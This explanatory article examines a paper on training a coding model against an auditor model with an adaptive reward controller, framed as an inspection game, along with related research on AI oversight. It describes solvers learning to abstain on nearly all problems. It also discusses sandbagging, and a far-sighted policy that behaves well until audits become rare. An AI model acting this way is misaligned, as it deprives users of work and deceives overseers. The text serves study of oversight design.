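The experiment used one training run per method, so the reported confidence intervals reflect variation between problems but not between training runs. The methods had the same number of training updates, but training with an auditor also required generating its tests and running more code. Feedback in coding is unusually reliable because the team could run every program against known tests. It would be less reliable in most areas where developers want AI oversight.

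### How auditing and answering collapsed

Under the fixed default profile, the auditor almost stopped auditing, abstaining on 99.7% of programs by the 46th round. Agarwal and colleagues explain that once correct programs became common in training, the default rewards gave the auditor too little reason to keep looking for bugs. This matches the first half of the inspection game but not the second, because auditing didn't recover even though about 60% of the solver's attempts on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end.

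The training method is a likely reason the auditor did not start auditing again. The auditor writes eight responses to each program, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the auditor doesn't change. At an abstention rate of 99.7%, this happens about 98% of the time. Auditing again was also risky, because the default profile deducts two points for an invalid test and one for a test that fails a correct program. An auditor that wrote many faulty tests could lose points by auditing even when most programs were wrong. In the inspection game, by contrast, the auditor's incentive to audit returns as soon as misalignment does.

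With the auditor silent, the solver also had nothing to gain by abstaining. An uncaught wrong program earns 0.1, the same as abstaining, and a correct one earns 1, so submitting a program is always at least as good. If the auditor had caught half of the wrong programs, abstaining would have earned more on average whenever the chance of a correct program was below about 38%.

The opposite collapse occurred when the team trained a solver alone but gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on 97.5% of the held-out attempts and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. Its hallucination rate on the held-out problems was 0.010, far below the adaptive method's, but only 1.5% of its attempts were correct. With these rewards, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below 10%, so the reward alone doesn't justify abstaining on nearly everything. The solver had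 probably learned to abstain on hard problems and then began abstaining on easier ones too. At that abstention rate, all eight responses are abstentions in about 82% of groups, assuming the solver abstains equally often on every problem. Agarwal and colleagues cite several other studies in which fixed rewards for abstaining led to near-universal refusal.

### Did the controller stabilise anything?

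Elad Hazan, one of the paper's four authors, presented the work on the forum LessWrong in *alignment as equilibrium design*. He argues there for designing rewards, audits and corrections so that aligned behaviour is "the stable equilibrium". In the paper's model, however, the equilibrium is unstable, and the controller is supposed to hold the models near a state that isn't an equilibrium.

A commenter asked for an experiment to tell these apart, which would start with a solver that performs well, continue training with both models' rewards fixed, and check whether the performance lasts. Hazan answered other points in the same comment but not this one, and the revised paper reports no such test. The run with the default profile doesn't answer the question, because it started from the untrained models and never reached the good state. A proper test would start several copies from the end of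 the adaptive run, freeze a different profile in all but one, and let that one continue with the controller for comparison.

If performance lasted under fixed rewards, the controller would have been needed only to reach a good state, and the developer could switch it off. If performance decayed, the developer would have to keep running both the controller and the trusted tests it depends on.

A comparison of saved models from the adaptive run counts against the simplest kind of endless cycling, in which each model only exploits its current opponent. The team paired eight versions of the solver with eight versions of the auditor. Averaged over all the auditors, the solver's value rose from 0.049 for the earliest version to 0.242 for the last. If the models had been cycling in this way, later solvers would have done badly against some of the earlier auditors. The auditor's average peaked at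 0.197 about a quarter of the way through and ended at 0.173, so most of the later gain came from the solver. These results show that the run made lasting progress, but not what would have happened after the rewards stopped changing.

The commenter also asked why the default profile should count as a strong baseline. Hazan replied that it was the profile the bandit used most. But in the revised paper, the controller used the default profile in nine rounds and each of three others in eleven. The paper instead defends the baseline by its final estimated value, which ranked third among the eight profiles and was within 0.007 of the best.

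That estimate comes from rounds in which the default profile took over from other profiles. Its value there was about 0.27, but when the team used it for the whole run, the value stayed negative. A profile can look good for one round because the others have kept the auditor active. The resulting gap is included in policy regret but not in ordinary regret, though its size here is only approximate because the two figures come from different evaluations.

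The usage counts also raise doubt about whether the controller selected anything. It used each profile eight to eleven times in 80 rounds. The final estimates ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random draws around them had a standard deviation of at least 0.3, so by then the choice was close to random. The benefit may have come from rotating the rewards, or from the average of the eight profiles, rather than from finding the best one.

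The commenter suggested using the average profile as a baseline. Hazan agreed that it was worth adding but expected it to make little difference, and argued that even a good result would support the method, since nobody could find the average without running the bandit. But the profiles were used so evenly that the average is close to the plain mean of all eight, which a developer can calculate before training. Under that mean, abstaining earns 0.169 and an uncaught wrong program earns 0.013. Even if the auditor flagged nothing, abstaining would have a higher expected reward than submitting a program when the chance of success is below about 16%. Under the default profile it never would. Neither the binary reward nor the main solver-only baseline rewarded abstaining, so better fixed rewards for abstaining could explain a large part of the fall in hallucination.

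Training on an average profile differs slightly from rotating the profiles, because the training method compares rewards within each group of eight responses. Comparing the bandit with both a fixed average and a random rotation would show whether selection helped. Agarwal and colleagues did test how often to switch profiles, keeping total training roughly equal. Forty rounds of 150 updates per model did better than 80 rounds of 75 or 160 rounds of 38. They take this as a sign that the models need time to adapt before the controller judges a profile, but again they ran each schedule only once.

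The deepest disagreement on the forum was about the reviewer's verdict. A commenter pointed out that many alignment methods work well given a perfect review that takes moderate resources, and that it is harder to get good behaviour where nobody can check it. Hazan replied that the approach adds a training signal from the interaction between models and doesn't replace other methods.

### When the review is wrong

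Agarwal and colleagues extend the model to imperfect reviews. Suppose a review flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. Suppose also that a solver trying to do the right thing still produces a bad output 5% of the time, and a misaligned solver produces a good one equally often. An audit then punishes misalignment less reliably, so with the same rewards as before, the audit rate needed to deter it rises from 25% to about 35%.

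Errors also change what happens when the developer raises the auditor's reward for catches. Even if the solver always tries to align, 14% of its outputs now receive a negative verdict, some because of its own errors and some because of the reviewer's. Once a catch is worth more than about 5.1 points, the auditor does better by auditing everything, and the models settle into a pure equilibrium in which the solver always tries to align and the auditor always audits. This gives up the savings that selective auditing was meant to provide, and much of the auditor's reward would come from good outputs that the review wrongly condemned.

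The paper proposes another arrangement but does not test it on language models. The auditor screens every output and sends the ones it flags to a trusted judge. A random share ρ of the unflagged outputs also goes to the judge, and neither the policy nor the auditor knows which. When the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so the auditor can no longer leave errors unflagged without risk.

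Random review works like the committed audit rate described above, because it doesn't fall when the solver improves. With an accurate judge and ρ at 10%, a misaligned output has a 10% chance of review even if the auditor never flags anything. That deters the solver only if the penalty for being caught is more than 0.5/0.1 = 5 points, compared with 2 in the original example. If the auditor flags 60% of misaligned outputs, their total chance of review is 64%, and a penalty of 2 is more than enough. Harsher penalties do help here, because they can't reduce the random reviews.

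A selector that judges rewards by the reviewed outputs must also correct for how those outputs were chosen. Every flagged output gets a review but only a tenth of the others do, so each reviewed output that the auditor didn't flag should count ten times. The resulting average is correct in expectation but noisy when ρ is small.

### Other equilibrium models of AI oversight

Whether a policy and its auditor settle into a balance depends partly on how far their interests conflict. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati describe a more cooperative case in *The Oversight Game* (2025). At each step, an AI agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. Oversight takes place only if the agent asks and the human chooses to oversee. Agarwal and colleagues note that this model has the structure of a *potential game*, in which a single quantity rises whenever either player makes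 a change that benefits them. With finitely many options, players who take turns improving must eventually stop, because the quantity can't rise forever. The inspection game has no such quantity, since a series of changes that each benefit the player making them can lead back to the start. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their cooperative model has a weakness, which is that the agent must submit to oversight voluntarily.

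Spot checks also disciplined language models in a small experiment. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tested agents that had to support their decisions with claims an auditor could verify. Under strict punishment, the share of audits that failed dropped to 17%. The paper concludes that random checks of a few claims can keep a whole report honest. The low failure rate is only partial evidence of this, because an audit that checks fewer claims also finds fewer errors. If each claim independently had a 20% chance of being false, checking one claim would expose an error in 20% of reports, while checking three would expose at least one error in 49% of reports. The experimenters also set the audit budget, so the auditor couldn't check less as the agents improved.

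A developer may not know the policy's preferences or capabilities, and so may not know Ω or the solver's real chance of success. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to reward an AI agent when both are unknown. The rewards must get the agent to report honestly and then to act as instructed. The theory relies on the agent being able to hide an ability but not fake one it lacks. One of the paper's examples is *sandbagging*, in which a capable agent pretends to be less capable. Rewarding abstention could encourage sandbagging in a solver like the one in the coding experiment, because an abstention looks the same whether the problem was too hard or the solver held back.

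Their framework is static, whereas a selector's choices affect later rounds. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies agents that act over time and whose current reports and actions affect how much control they face later. The prospect of looser or tighter control then itself acts as a reward or penalty. If a controller responds to good behaviour by cutting audits, as the auditor does in the inspection game, a far-sighted policy could have a reason to behave well until audits become rare.
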